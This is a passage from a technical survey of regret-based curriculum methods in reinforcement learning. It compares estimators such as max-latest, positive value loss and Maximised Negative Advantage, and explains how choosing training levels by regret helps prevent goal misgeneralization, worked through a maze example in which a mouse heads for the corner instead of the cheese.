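Dennis and colleagues estimated the best return by training another agent. Their method, PAIRED, has a *protagonist*, which is the agent the designers want to train, an *antagonist*, and a teacher that generates levels. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the score is

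highest return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist.

The teacher and the antagonist train to raise the regret estimate, and the protagonist trains to lower it. On level A, the estimate is zero because neither agent gets any reward. On level B, it is high if the antagonist navigates well enough to reach the corner, and zero if the antagonist also gets lost.

The result on level C depends on what the antagonist has learned. Both agents practise on the same levels, and if the cheese was nearly always in the corner, both may have learned to go there. If they did, the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is 1. Using the antagonist's best attempt helps a little, since it needs to succeed only once. But a high regret estimate shows only that the antagonist did better, which could be because it navigated well or because it looked for the cheese.

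Dennis and colleagues' definition assumes an antagonist trained to optimality on the level, which is not possible when the teacher keeps changing the levels. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the antagonist can end up with no learning signal, which makes the regret estimate poor, and uses a learned feasibility classifier instead. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that the PAIRED teacher in a car-racing game often exploited chance differences between the two agents by producing simple tracks that favoured the antagonist.

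### The best return so far

A cheaper substitute for the best possible return is the best return that the agent itself has ever achieved on the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this version *max-latest*:

max-latest = highest return ever achieved on the level − average return of the current policy.

On levels B and C, the score is zero until the mouse reaches the cheese at least once. After one lucky success, the score stays high as long as the mouse keeps missing the cheese, because the success remains on record. The estimator therefore can't detect the wrong goal until the mouse reaches the cheese by accident, which becomes less likely as the mouse's habit of pursuing the wrong goal strengthens.

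A little algebra shows how slowly max-latest turns into regret. Suppose the mouse makes K attempts on a new level, each with success rate p, and the teacher computes both terms from those attempts. Without discounting, the expected score is

1 − (1−p)^K − p.

The expected score is zero for K = 1, because the highest and average returns are equal. For K = 2 it equals p(1−p), which is the learnability. It approaches the true regret of 1−p only with many attempts. If p = 0.05, the true regret is 0.95, while the expected score is 0.05 after two attempts, 0.35 after ten and 0.87 after fifty. A teacher that discards low-scoring levels after only a few attempts would often discard a level like this.

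*Maximum Monte Carlo*, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, uses the same record of the highest return but replaces the average return with predictions. Many agents contain a *critic*, a part that predicts the future return from the current state, alongside the policy that picks actions. If R_max is the highest return so far, V(s_t) the critic's prediction at step t and T the length of the episode, the score is

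(1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t)).

When rewards come throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues use only the value prediction at the start, so the score is R_max − V(s_0). With an accurate critic, Maximum Monte Carlo behaves much like max-latest, giving B and C a score of zero before the first success and a high score afterwards.

Mead and colleagues object that an agent is least likely to have had a good attempt on the hardest levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed the same weakness in Keys and Chests, where an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance on levels with few chests.

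### Positive value loss

The other common estimator, *positive value loss*, needs no record of past attempts. It measures by how much the agent does better than its critic predicted, and counts any shortfall as zero. The surprise at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward. A positive δ_t means that the step turned out better than predicted. The score adds up the surprises from each step onwards, gives later ones less weight through a factor λ between 0 and 1, replaces negative sums with zero and takes the average:

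(1/T) Σ_t max(0, Σ_(k≥t) (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k).

Jiang and colleagues describe this score as an estimate of regret but warn that it is highly biased, because the critic's targets depend on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. Mead and colleagues find the match with regret puzzling, since the score is higher on levels where the agent does better than expected.

In a simple case, positive value loss equals learnability. Suppose the critic correctly predicts the success probability p throughout an attempt, λ is 1 and nothing is discounted. A success has probability p and gives a surprise of 1−p. A failure gives a surprise of −p, which the formula replaces with zero, so the expected score is p(1−p). With an accurate critic, positive value loss is therefore zero on A, B and C, as learnability is.

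### When the critic expects cheese in the corner

The discussion so far has assumed an accurate critic. But the critic learned from the same levels as the policy, and if the cheese was nearly always in the corner, the critic may predict reward there whether or not the cheese is present. The results below are derived from the formulas, and no published experiment appears to have measured these scores on such levels.

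Suppose the corner is three steps from the mouse and the cheese is two steps away in another direction, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95. The true regret of a mouse that ignores the cheese is 0.9. To keep the sums short, assume the episode ends when the mouse reaches the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a variant of the maze in which reaching a dish, rather than the corner, ends the episode.

A critic that predicts cheese in the corner assigns a value of 0.81 at the start, 0.9 after one step and 1 after two. The mouse walks towards the corner, so the first two steps match these predictions and their surprises are zero. On the last step the predicted reward doesn't arrive, and the surprise is −1. The weighted sums of surprises starting from each of the three steps are −0.73, −0.86 and −1. Positive value loss replaces negative sums with zero, so the score is zero.

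Clipping removes the only evidence of the mistake. The original version of prioritized level replay (PLR) used a score that averaged the absolute values of these sums, which would have given 0.86. Jiang and colleagues dropped that score because it does not generally correspond to regret and can favour policies with erratic results. It would not have reliably indicated a wrong goal either, because a mouse that walks to an open corner on level A has the same disappointing last step and also gets 0.86.

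The maximum Monte Carlo score falls instead. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, R_max is 0 and the score is minus the critic's average prediction, or −0.90. If the mouse once took the direct route, R_max is 0.9 and the average prediction of 0.90 almost exactly cancels it, so the score is about zero. An accurate critic would have given a score of 0.9. In the worst case, the teacher would rank the level below one that the mouse has mastered. Without discounting, the mastered level D scores 0, and level C scores −1 before the first success.

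In the ordinary maze the episode continues after the mouse reaches the corner, so the Maximum Monte Carlo score depends on what the critic predicts while the mouse waits there. The score stays low if the prediction stays near 1, but if the prediction drops to zero, the long wait pulls the average back up towards R_max. Positive value loss is zero in both cases. If the critic predicts v, between 0 and 1, for a mouse standing in the empty corner, the surprise is γv − 1 on arrival and γv − v on each step of waiting, and neither can be positive. Positive value loss could rise above zero only if the predictions were inconsistent, for example if they jumped up each time the mouse stepped out of the corner.

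Langosco and colleagues provide evidence that critics learn such expectations. They recorded the value predictions of the critic from a CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The high predictions at an end without a coin correspond to the case of v near 1.

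But the critic and the policy can learn different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. The derivation still holds, because it requires only that the critic predict reward somewhere along the mouse's route. However, one cannot infer the critic's predictions from watching the agent move.

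The CoinRun agent also never saw a misplaced coin in training, whereas an agent that practises on levels like C should eventually learn that the cheese isn't always in the corner. Whether it practises on them depends on the score. In Jiang and colleagues' robust version of PLR, the agent attempts new random levels only to score them, and learns only from levels the teacher chooses to replay. A mistaken critic could give level C a low score, in which case the teacher would not replay it and the critic would not be trained on the experience that would correct it.

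### A test on 2,500 levels

Critics make mistakes even without a proxy goal, and Rutherford and colleagues measured how much this affects the two standard estimators. They used single-robot JaxNav and their best agent trained using PLR and Maximum Monte Carlo. They collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on each level again, for 512 steps in ten parallel copies, and compared the estimators' scores with success rate and learnability.

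Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues concluded that the estimators favour levels the agent can already solve.

The lack of correlation between Maximum Monte Carlo and learnability is only weak evidence that it estimates regret badly. Exact regret falls steadily as p rises, while learnability, p(1−p), rises and then falls. If success rates were evenly spread, exact regret would have no linear correlation with learnability either. The correlation with success rate is stronger evidence, because a good estimate of regret should fall clearly as the agent succeeds more often. Maximum Monte Carlo didn't, and unsolvable levels cannot explain this because they can only appear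 in the lowest of the ten bands. Positive value loss correlates weakly with learnability, which is roughly what the calculation with an accurate critic predicts once a lot of noise is added.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes the problem, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't easily tell how promising its position is. They also found that regret worked well as a score where they could compute it exactly, which suggests that the problem is in the estimates. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge for UED.

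### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues designed a newer estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, to find harder levels. It compares the best prospects the agent had during an attempt with what came of them. For a starting step t and a horizon of k steps, let

Q(t, k) = r_t + γr_(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1) r_(t+k−1) + γ^k V(s_(t+k)),

which is the reward collected over k steps plus the critic's prediction for the rest. The estimated regret over n steps is

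G(t, n) = max over k from 0 to n of Q(t, k) − Q(t, n).

If the mouse stood next to the cheese after two steps and had wandered off after ten, Q(t, 2) is high, Q(t, 10) is low, and the difference is an estimate of what it threw away. The full score averages over horizons and over the steps of the episode:

score = S × (1/T) Σ_t (1−λ) Σ_(n≥0) λ^n G(t, n).

The factor S is 1 if the agent has ever solved the level and 0 otherwise.

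If the critic is accurate and the environment is deterministic, the formula gives a lower bound on regret, because the best policy must do at least as well as the current policy would from the best point it reached. On level C this bound is valid but uninformative. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a true value of zero at every step, so the score is zero even though the true regret is 0.9.

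An over-optimistic critic raises this score, whereas it lowers the older estimators' scores. On the three-step walk to the corner, the critic's predictions rise to 1, but no reward arrives. Without the factor S, the score is 0.82, which is close to the true regret even though the critic was wrong about where the reward was. A mouse that walks to the open corner on level A also gets 0.82, but the true regret there is zero. Mead and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimistic predictions can give unsolvable levels high scores. They added S to prevent this, but S also keeps level C's score at zero until the mouse first reaches the cheese.

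The table applies the estimators to the same walk on level C. The "accurate" critic predicts no reward, and the "mistaken" critic predicts reward in the corner. In the last two columns, the mouse has reached the cheese by the direct route once, long ago.

| Estimator | Never reached, accurate | Never reached, mistaken | Reached once, accurate | Reached once, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-latest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
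| Max-latest | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximised Negative Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

The formulas use rewards, predictions and past or possible returns, but not where the mouse went. If the mouse on level B fails through lack of skill and these quantities are the same, every entry in the table is also the same. In practice, a lost mouse may score slightly differently because its critic's predictions rise and fall as it wanders, but that difference would not reliably indicate why it failed.

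The new estimate works well for finding levels that demand more skill. In ordinary Minigrid mazes, both PLR and ACCEL performed better with it than with the two older estimators. In mazes where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, PLR did extremely poorly with either older estimator, but with the new one it was the best of the methods that replay random levels. Mead and colleagues got even better results, especially in larger mazes, with a teacher that builds each level piece by piece as the agent explores it, although training took about four times as long. Like the other tests of skill, these mazes had no built-in proxy goal.

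### Critics that lose the order of outcomes

A critic that is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere would do little harm to a score like Maximum Monte Carlo, because teachers usually rank levels, and subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the ranking. A critic does more harm when it no longer predicts higher returns where returns are higher.

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, found this happening over long training runs. They trained agents with PLR for two billion steps in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles in three sizes. To check the critic, they computed the rank correlation across states between the predicted return and the return that followed. The correlation fell somewhat in medium levels and most in large ones. In the large levels, positive value loss stayed high while the solve rate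 and learnability were low.

This is a different error from the one in the cheese maze, where positive value loss is too low. A high score can also come from a level on which the agent is making little progress. According to their listed settings, PLR used Maximum Monte Carlo as its replay score, so the training levels had high positive value loss, but that may not be why the teacher chose them.

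Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed how the agent learned without changing the teacher's rule. They limited the size of the critic's weights and trained it to predict a distribution over ranges of values instead of a single number. The critic ranked outcomes much more accurately, positive value loss fell, and the agents solved more levels. The experiment shows that the same estimator can give quite different scores depending on the quality of the critic. Because several things improved together, it doesn't prove that the better ranking caused the better performance.

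Another response is to score levels without estimating regret. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, argue that scores computed from a critic inherit its errors, and they measure how far a trial update on a level moves the policy's parameters:

score = (1/α) × ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²,

where θ stands for the parameters before and after the update and α is the step size. For a small step along the true gradient, this approximates the improvement on that level. On unfamiliar Minigrid mazes, the average over the middle half of results was 0.964, against 0.808 for the strongest competing method.

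The critic can still affect the score through the policy update. When the reward that the critic predicted in the corner does not arrive, the policy's parameters change, so level C can get a high score without a single success. That would be an advantage over positive value loss. But the same walk on level A would score just as high, and the score on level C would shrink as the policy became more consistent, because a policy that almost always chooses the same move has a gradient close to zero for that move.

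## What happens when levels are chosen by regret without a diagnosis

Regret doesn't show why an agent failed, but training on high-regret levels may correct the failure anyway. If the mouse walks past the cheese to the corner, its regret on that level is high, so the teacher picks the level again, and the mouse can earn reward there only by reaching the cheese. The teacher also repeats mazes where the mouse gets lost, because regret is high there too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization, then tested existing methods in three environments. Teachers that chose levels by regret usually succeeded where training on random levels failed, without any information about the wrong goal. The clearest exception came from a poor estimate of regret.

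### How a good average can hide a wrong goal

Standard reinforcement learning seeks a high average return over a fixed mix of levels. A wrong goal can survive this when distinguishing levels are rare. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, where the agent works after training. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and on each distinguishing level some optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal costs more than δ of true return. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose it may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

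α ≤ ε,

then at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal optimally on every level and falls short of the best true return in deployment by more than βδ.

They prove it by constructing the policy. On non-distinguishing levels, it pursues the proxy goal optimally, which by definition is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing. On distinguishing levels, it pursues the proxy goal in a way that loses more than δ. It can't lose more than 1 on any of them, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In deployment, it loses more than δ on a share β of the levels.

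If one training level in 1,000 has cheese away from the corner, a mouse that ignores the cheese in that level loses at most 0.001 of its average return, but the same mouse loses nearly all of its return if every deployment level is like level C. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. How likely this is depends on what the agent's neural network learns most easily, which the theorem doesn't model.

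### Why low worst-case regret rules it out

Minimax regret uses the worst case instead of the average. It selects the policy that minimizes the highest regret any choice of levels could produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of this minimum earns a true return within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels from the same environment.

The proof is short. Regret in deployment can't exceed worst-case regret, which is at most ε above the lowest achievable value. That value is zero, because the policy sees the whole level and can therefore act optimally on each one. So

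regret in deployment ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 0 + ε.

When levels are chosen by regret, it no longer matters how rare distinguishing levels are. With γ = 0.999, a mouse that ignores cheese five steps away has a regret of 0.996. If ε is 0.05, no acceptable policy can do this on even one level in a billion. The proof limits regret from any cause, without using the proxy goal or the definition of a distinguishing level, so it also rules out a mouse that misses the cheese because it gets lost.

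Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must satisfy the minimax regret condition. If the teacher is imperfect but its levels always produce regret within η of the worst case, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + η.

Dennis and colleagues had already proved a related result for tasks where success and failure are clearly separated. If the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of returns within either group, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy. The cheese maze meets the condition about returns with γ = 0.999, since successes earn between 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0. It would not with γ = 0.9, because a twenty-step success would earn only 0.14, which is closer to the return for a failure than to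 the return for a quick success.

### What the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the teacher can train the agent on distinguishing levels and that the reward on those levels is right, but not that anyone knows the proxy goal or can recognize such a level. If the simulator can only put cheese in the corner, a mouse with the wrong goal has no regret on any level. A designer who has never thought about cheese elsewhere may also have written a reward that is wrong there, and choosing levels by regret would then train the agent toward the wrong behaviour.

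The theorem also describes the result of ideal training, which practical methods may never reach. Monette and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees hold only if the agent and teacher reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They consider this unlikely with neural networks. They prove that their own method converges when the teacher adjusts the probabilities of a finite set of levels faster than the agent learns, and receives a bonus for spreading its choices. But it converges to a point where small changes bring no further improvement, and worst-case regret could still be high there. In practice, they also relaxed some of the proof's assumptions because this improved performance.

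### Three environments with a built-in proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested how close existing methods come to the ideal. Their first environment, Cheese in the Corner, is the maze used in the earlier examples.

In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish. The cheese and the dish share a square on ordinary levels and are usually on different squares on distinguishing levels. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that goes to the dish can't come back for the cheese. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids of ones and zeros. One grid marks the cheese, but six identical grids mark the dish, which makes the dish easier to learn.

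In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use. The division between the two kinds of level is approximate, because the best order for collecting keys and opening chests depends on the layout.

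Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training mix, with baselines of 0 and 100 per cent. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese environments and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The researchers measured each agent's average return on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, and separately checked that agents with low returns were pursuing the proxy goal. Some test levels have no solution, so the agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels show how high a return to expect.

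### Three ways to choose the levels

Domain randomization, the simplest method, trains the agent on one random batch from the mix after another.

Robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR) separates searching from training:

1. In about two cycles out of three, it draws new levels from the mix, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates its regret.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer of 4,096.
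3. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the buffer, trains the agent on them and updates their estimates.

Step 3 favours levels with high estimated regret. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that the step also accounts for the age of each estimate, since an old one may no longer fit the current policy.

Jiang and colleagues justified the ban on training during the search by modelling the method as a game with two teachers, one that maximizes regret and one that picks levels at random. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the regret-maximizing teacher supplies a fraction r of the training levels. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to 2(1−r). If r is one half, this limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If the agent trains only on replayed levels, r is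 1 and the excess is zero.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After training the agent on a replayed level, ACCEL makes an altered copy, estimates the agent's regret on it and keeps the copy if the estimate is high enough. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. That assumption fits level C well, because moving a wall seldom changes the regret of a mouse that ignores the cheese.

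Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied twelve small edits to each copy. In the cheese maze, these edits added or removed walls or moved the mouse's starting square, but never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one. They ran both regret-based methods with max-latest, which uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level, and with oracle-latest, which computes the best possible return.

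### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Agents trained on random levels pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels were fairly common. The table shows roughly what share of training levels had to be distinguishing for each method to avoid this.

| Environment | Domain randomization | ACCEL with oracle-latest |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | 0.001% |
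| Keys and Chests | 10% | 0.001% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried no share between zero and 0.001 per cent, so the true threshold may be lower. The other combinations fell in between, except in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent, half the share that was enough for random levels in CoinRun. Robust PLR with max-latest was generally the weakest.

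In every environment, each teacher chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the original mix, except for max-latest in Keys and Chests. As these levels became rarer in the mix, the teachers chose them less often, and eventually the agent failed to generalize correctly. This supports the proposed explanation that regret works by giving the agent more practice on the levels where its goal matters.

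A rough calculation from the training settings shows how few distinguishing levels ACCEL needed. If each of the 256 parallel simulations gets one new level per batch, domain randomization uses about 1.6 million levels over 200 million steps. If 0.001 per cent of those are distinguishing, it encounters about 16. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, so it also finds about 16, but it can replay and copy them. Robust PLR draws about twice as many new levels and finds about 31 distinguishing ones, but it can't copy them. Even if it kept them all, they would fill less than 1 per cent of its buffer.

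Experiments with other edits confirm that copying matters. In one version of ACCEL, the last edit reset the cheese position according to the original mix, so a copy of a distinguishing level usually became an ordinary one. This version performed worse than the main one. Another version, which could always move the cheese to a random square, prevented goal misgeneralization with either regret estimator, even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

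### Longer training and other checks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether domain randomization only needs more time to sample enough distinguishing levels by extending training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. When distinguishing levels had a 0.1 per cent share, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, the extra training helped progressively less, and the results remained worse than those of most regret-based methods after 200 million steps. A 200-million-step run took about 80 minutes with a regret-based method and 40 with domain randomization. At the same speed, the extended domain randomization run would take about five hours.

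The advantage of the regret-based methods also depended on how strongly the environment favoured the proxy goal. When only one grid marked the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. Extra grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1 per cent threshold in the table is therefore specific to a setup that made the wrong goal easy to learn.

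In another test, the distinguishing levels used for training had cheese only within a small area around the corner. Regret-based methods sometimes still produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze, while domain randomization failed for every size of area. When the researchers kept the walls fixed and placed cheese on 122 different squares, some regret-based agents missed it on certain squares. They checked only one training run per configuration, so the exact positions mean little, but a high average evidently can hide a few uncorrected failures.

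### Why Keys and Chests went wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than training on random levels, probably because max-latest depends on lucky successes, which are much rarer on levels with three chests than on levels with ten.

Suppose three chests are within reach on both kinds of level. On an ordinary level, the mouse opens two on average and has once opened three. On a distinguishing level, it opens one on average and has never opened more. Ignoring discounting, the true regret is 1 on the ordinary level and 2 on the distinguishing level, but max-latest estimates them as 1 and 0. The teacher therefore keeps the ordinary level and drops the distinguishing level, where the mouse has more to gain.

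ACCEL then makes the error worse by filling the buffer with variations of the levels it wrongly prefers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this is why it was misled more than robust PLR. With oracle-latest, ACCEL generalized correctly at every share above zero. Since only the estimator changed, this is strong evidence that the regret estimate caused the failure.

Mead and colleagues had similar trouble with the older estimators in their locked-door mazes, although there was no proxy goal. Sampling For Learnability also did poorly there. They argue that the older estimators avoid unsolvable levels only by favouring levels the agent already solves often. In larger mazes, 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, even their improved estimator did worse when the method had to find useful levels by random search.

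### A teacher that only minimizes return

If the cause of failure doesn't matter, a teacher might ignore regret and pick the levels where the agent's return is lowest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests by replacing the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's average return.

Maximising worst-case return fails in theory as soon as one level has no solution. Every policy earns zero on that level, so all policies have the same worst-case return, and a mouse that stands still counts as optimal. For most training mixes in the cheese maze, about 80 per cent of the levels in the teacher's buffer were unsolvable, though the share fell towards 50 per cent as distinguishing levels became more common. The generators produced fewer unsolvable levels, about 18 per cent of ordinary levels and about 7 per cent of distinguishing ones. The rate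 was higher for ordinary levels because their cheese is in a corner, which walls cut off more easily than an interior square.

The agents did poorly even on ordinary levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents seldom received any reward to learn from. Regret-based teachers, in contrast, quickly removed unsolvable levels from their buffers. A teacher therefore needs to know at least whether the agent could have done better, which is the part of the diagnosis that regret provides.

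### When regret can't fall

When an agent can't see everything, some of its regret may be irreducible, so high regret doesn't always mean the agent can improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Reaching it earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. An agent that guesses at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 on each maze, and no policy has a lower worst case. If ordinary mazes offer a reward of 0.9, regret there never exceeds 0.9. An ideal regret-maximizing teacher then offers only the T-mazes, even though the agent could still improve on the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

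Several experiments were designed to produce the effect. They gave the teacher exact regret, so estimation errors played no part. With the T-mazes available, robust PLR almost stopped choosing ordinary mazes, and its agents performed poorly on them. In another task, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the teacher could reveal or hide the answer. Rewards and penalties were ten times as large when the answer was hidden. Robust PLR trained its agents almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and they failed even when the answer was visible. The results were milder when the teacher could blindfold the agent. The agent trained almost exclusively on blindfolded levels but still learned to solve many ordinary mazes.

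The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. Once regret has had time to settle on the first set of levels, it moves on to levels that the agent can tell apart from them, and leaves the agent's behaviour on the earlier levels unchanged. In a simulated four-legged walking task, ReMiDi scored 257, against −50 for robust PLR. However, it requires knowing which observations could occur on which levels, and this is often impractical. Beukman and colleagues say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because teachers used imperfect estimates of regret.

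Stagnation could leave a wrong goal uncorrected. Suppose the ordinary mazes in this example contain cheese away from the corner, and the mouse ignores it. Its regret there is at most 0.9, but the T-mazes have higher regret, so the teacher keeps choosing them and never corrects the mistake. No experiment has tested this combination, but the outcome follows from the theory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents with partial vision by adding a term to the permitted loss. The term is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, minus the lowest average regret any policy can achieve on the deployment levels. Here the term is 1 − 0 = 1, more than the entire reward available in an ordinary maze, so the guarantee no longer rules out any behaviour there.

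### Does training need the diagnosis?

The experiments with built-in proxy goals are good evidence that choosing levels by regret often works without a diagnosis. A designer who knew that the mouse was heading for the corner could put the cheese elsewhere. A proxy goal that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with, but regret can still expose it. With exact regret and the ability to copy levels, the method needed only a handful of useful examples in all three environments.

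Yet all of these environments are small grid worlds, each with one proxy goal and a reward that was correct on every level. Oracle-latest also used a solver, which larger environments lack. The weakness of estimated regret is an experimental finding too, and it is likely to matter most when an agent has firmly learned a wrong goal and rarely succeeds by luck.

Even when regret is measured exactly, practice on a high-regret level isn't guaranteed to help. Monette and colleagues note that the agent may learn nothing from such a level. This happens on level C as long as the mouse never reaches the cheese. In the cheese environments, agents evidently found the cheese often enough to learn, perhaps because regret-based training began before they had settled on going to the corner. Nobody appears to have tried using regret-based training to correct an agent whose wrong goal was already firmly established.

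A diagnosis could also improve the choice of the next level. If the agent failed to navigate, a teacher could keep the cheese in place and simplify the walls. If the agent pursued the wrong goal, the teacher could keep the walls simple and move the cheese. The experiments with different edits partly support this idea, since ACCEL did best when it could move the cheese freely. But that version moved the cheese after every replay, whatever the reason for the failure, and the researchers chose that edit knowing it would separate the two goals. The experiments show that the available edits matter, but not whether a diagnosis would help to choose among them.

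Regret may separate the two kinds of failure over time. Early in training, the mouse gets lost in many ordinary mazes, so distinguishing levels don't stand out. As it learns to navigate, its regret on ordinary levels falls, and the distinguishing levels, where it ignores the cheese, come to have the highest regret. This works only if the agent eventually masters most ordinary levels. If the environment keeps supplying harder mazes, failures of skill could fill the buffer and leave the wrong goal uncorrected for a long time. A diagnosis would then let the designer reserve some of the training for failures caused by the goal.

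No published experiment appears to have tested this argument about efficiency. A fair test would give two teachers the same regret estimates, possible edits and number of steps, but give only one of them information about which failures came from the wrong goal. The cheese maze would work if it also included mazes hard enough that the mouse still gets lost late in training.

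## Comparing true and proxy returns across levels

A designer who suspects a particular wrong goal can check for it by scoring the same behaviour twice, once with the ordinary return and once with the *proxy return*, which is what the agent would have earned if the reward had been for the suspected goal instead. For example, a mouse that collects no cheese but reaches the top-left corner nearly every time can evidently still navigate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this comparison to check that the low returns in their experiments came from a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill. This is the most direct test available, but it works only for a wrong goal that someone has already thought of.

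### Three measurements

The test requires both non-distinguishing levels, such as mazes with the cheese in the corner, and distinguishing levels, such as mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the true return on both kinds of level and the proxy return on the distinguishing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy reward was 1 the first time the mouse reached the corner. They used this reward only for evaluation.

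The table shows how to interpret the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe only the pattern for goal misgeneralization, and the other rows follow from the same reasoning.

| True return, non-distinguishing levels | True return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High or low | The agent pursues the true goal |
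| High | Low | High | Goal misgeneralization |
| High | Low | Low | Capability failure on unfamiliar levels, or a wrong goal that nobody guessed |
| Low | Low | Low | General capability failure |
| Low | High | High or low | The agent learned something that works only on the distinguishing levels |

The return on non-distinguishing levels is a check on basic skill. A competent agent does well on these levels whether it pursues the true goal or the proxy goal, so pursuing the proxy goal doesn't explain a low return.

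The test requires little compute. Evaluating an agent for 512 steps on each of 256 levels takes about 131,000 steps, less than 0.1 per cent of the 200 million training steps.

It is less clear what should count as high or low. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues formally specified how low a reward has to be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as the upper benchmark. Researchers often use an agent that acts at random as the lower one. Marklund and colleagues warn that this lower benchmark means different things in different environments, because random actions change very little in some and could do great damage in others. In the cheese maze, a better lower benchmark is how often a mouse that ignores the cheese would collect it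 by accident.

### Levels A to D

Without discounting, the mouse from the earlier examples gets these returns:

| Level | True return | Proxy return | Explanation suggested by the returns | Actual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Goal misgeneralization | Unsolvable level |
| B | 0 | 0 | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| C | 0 | 1 | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
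| D | 1 | 1 | None needed | None needed |

The proxy return separates B from C, which neither learnability nor regret could do, but it gives A and C the same result. Level A is strictly non-distinguishing, so it doesn't belong among the levels used to test the goal. In practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues sorted levels by whether the cheese was in the corner, which puts a level like A in the same group as C.

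The mouse on level A is heading for the corner, so a designer who concluded that it had the wrong goal would be right. However, its true return is zero because the cheese is out of reach, not because of that goal. Level A is also weak evidence about the goal, because no reward discourages a mouse from visiting the corner when it cannot reach the cheese. A mouse that fetches the cheese whenever it can, and otherwise goes to the corner, would get the same true and proxy returns. In a small maze, the designer can avoid this problem by searching for a path to the cheese before the evaluation.

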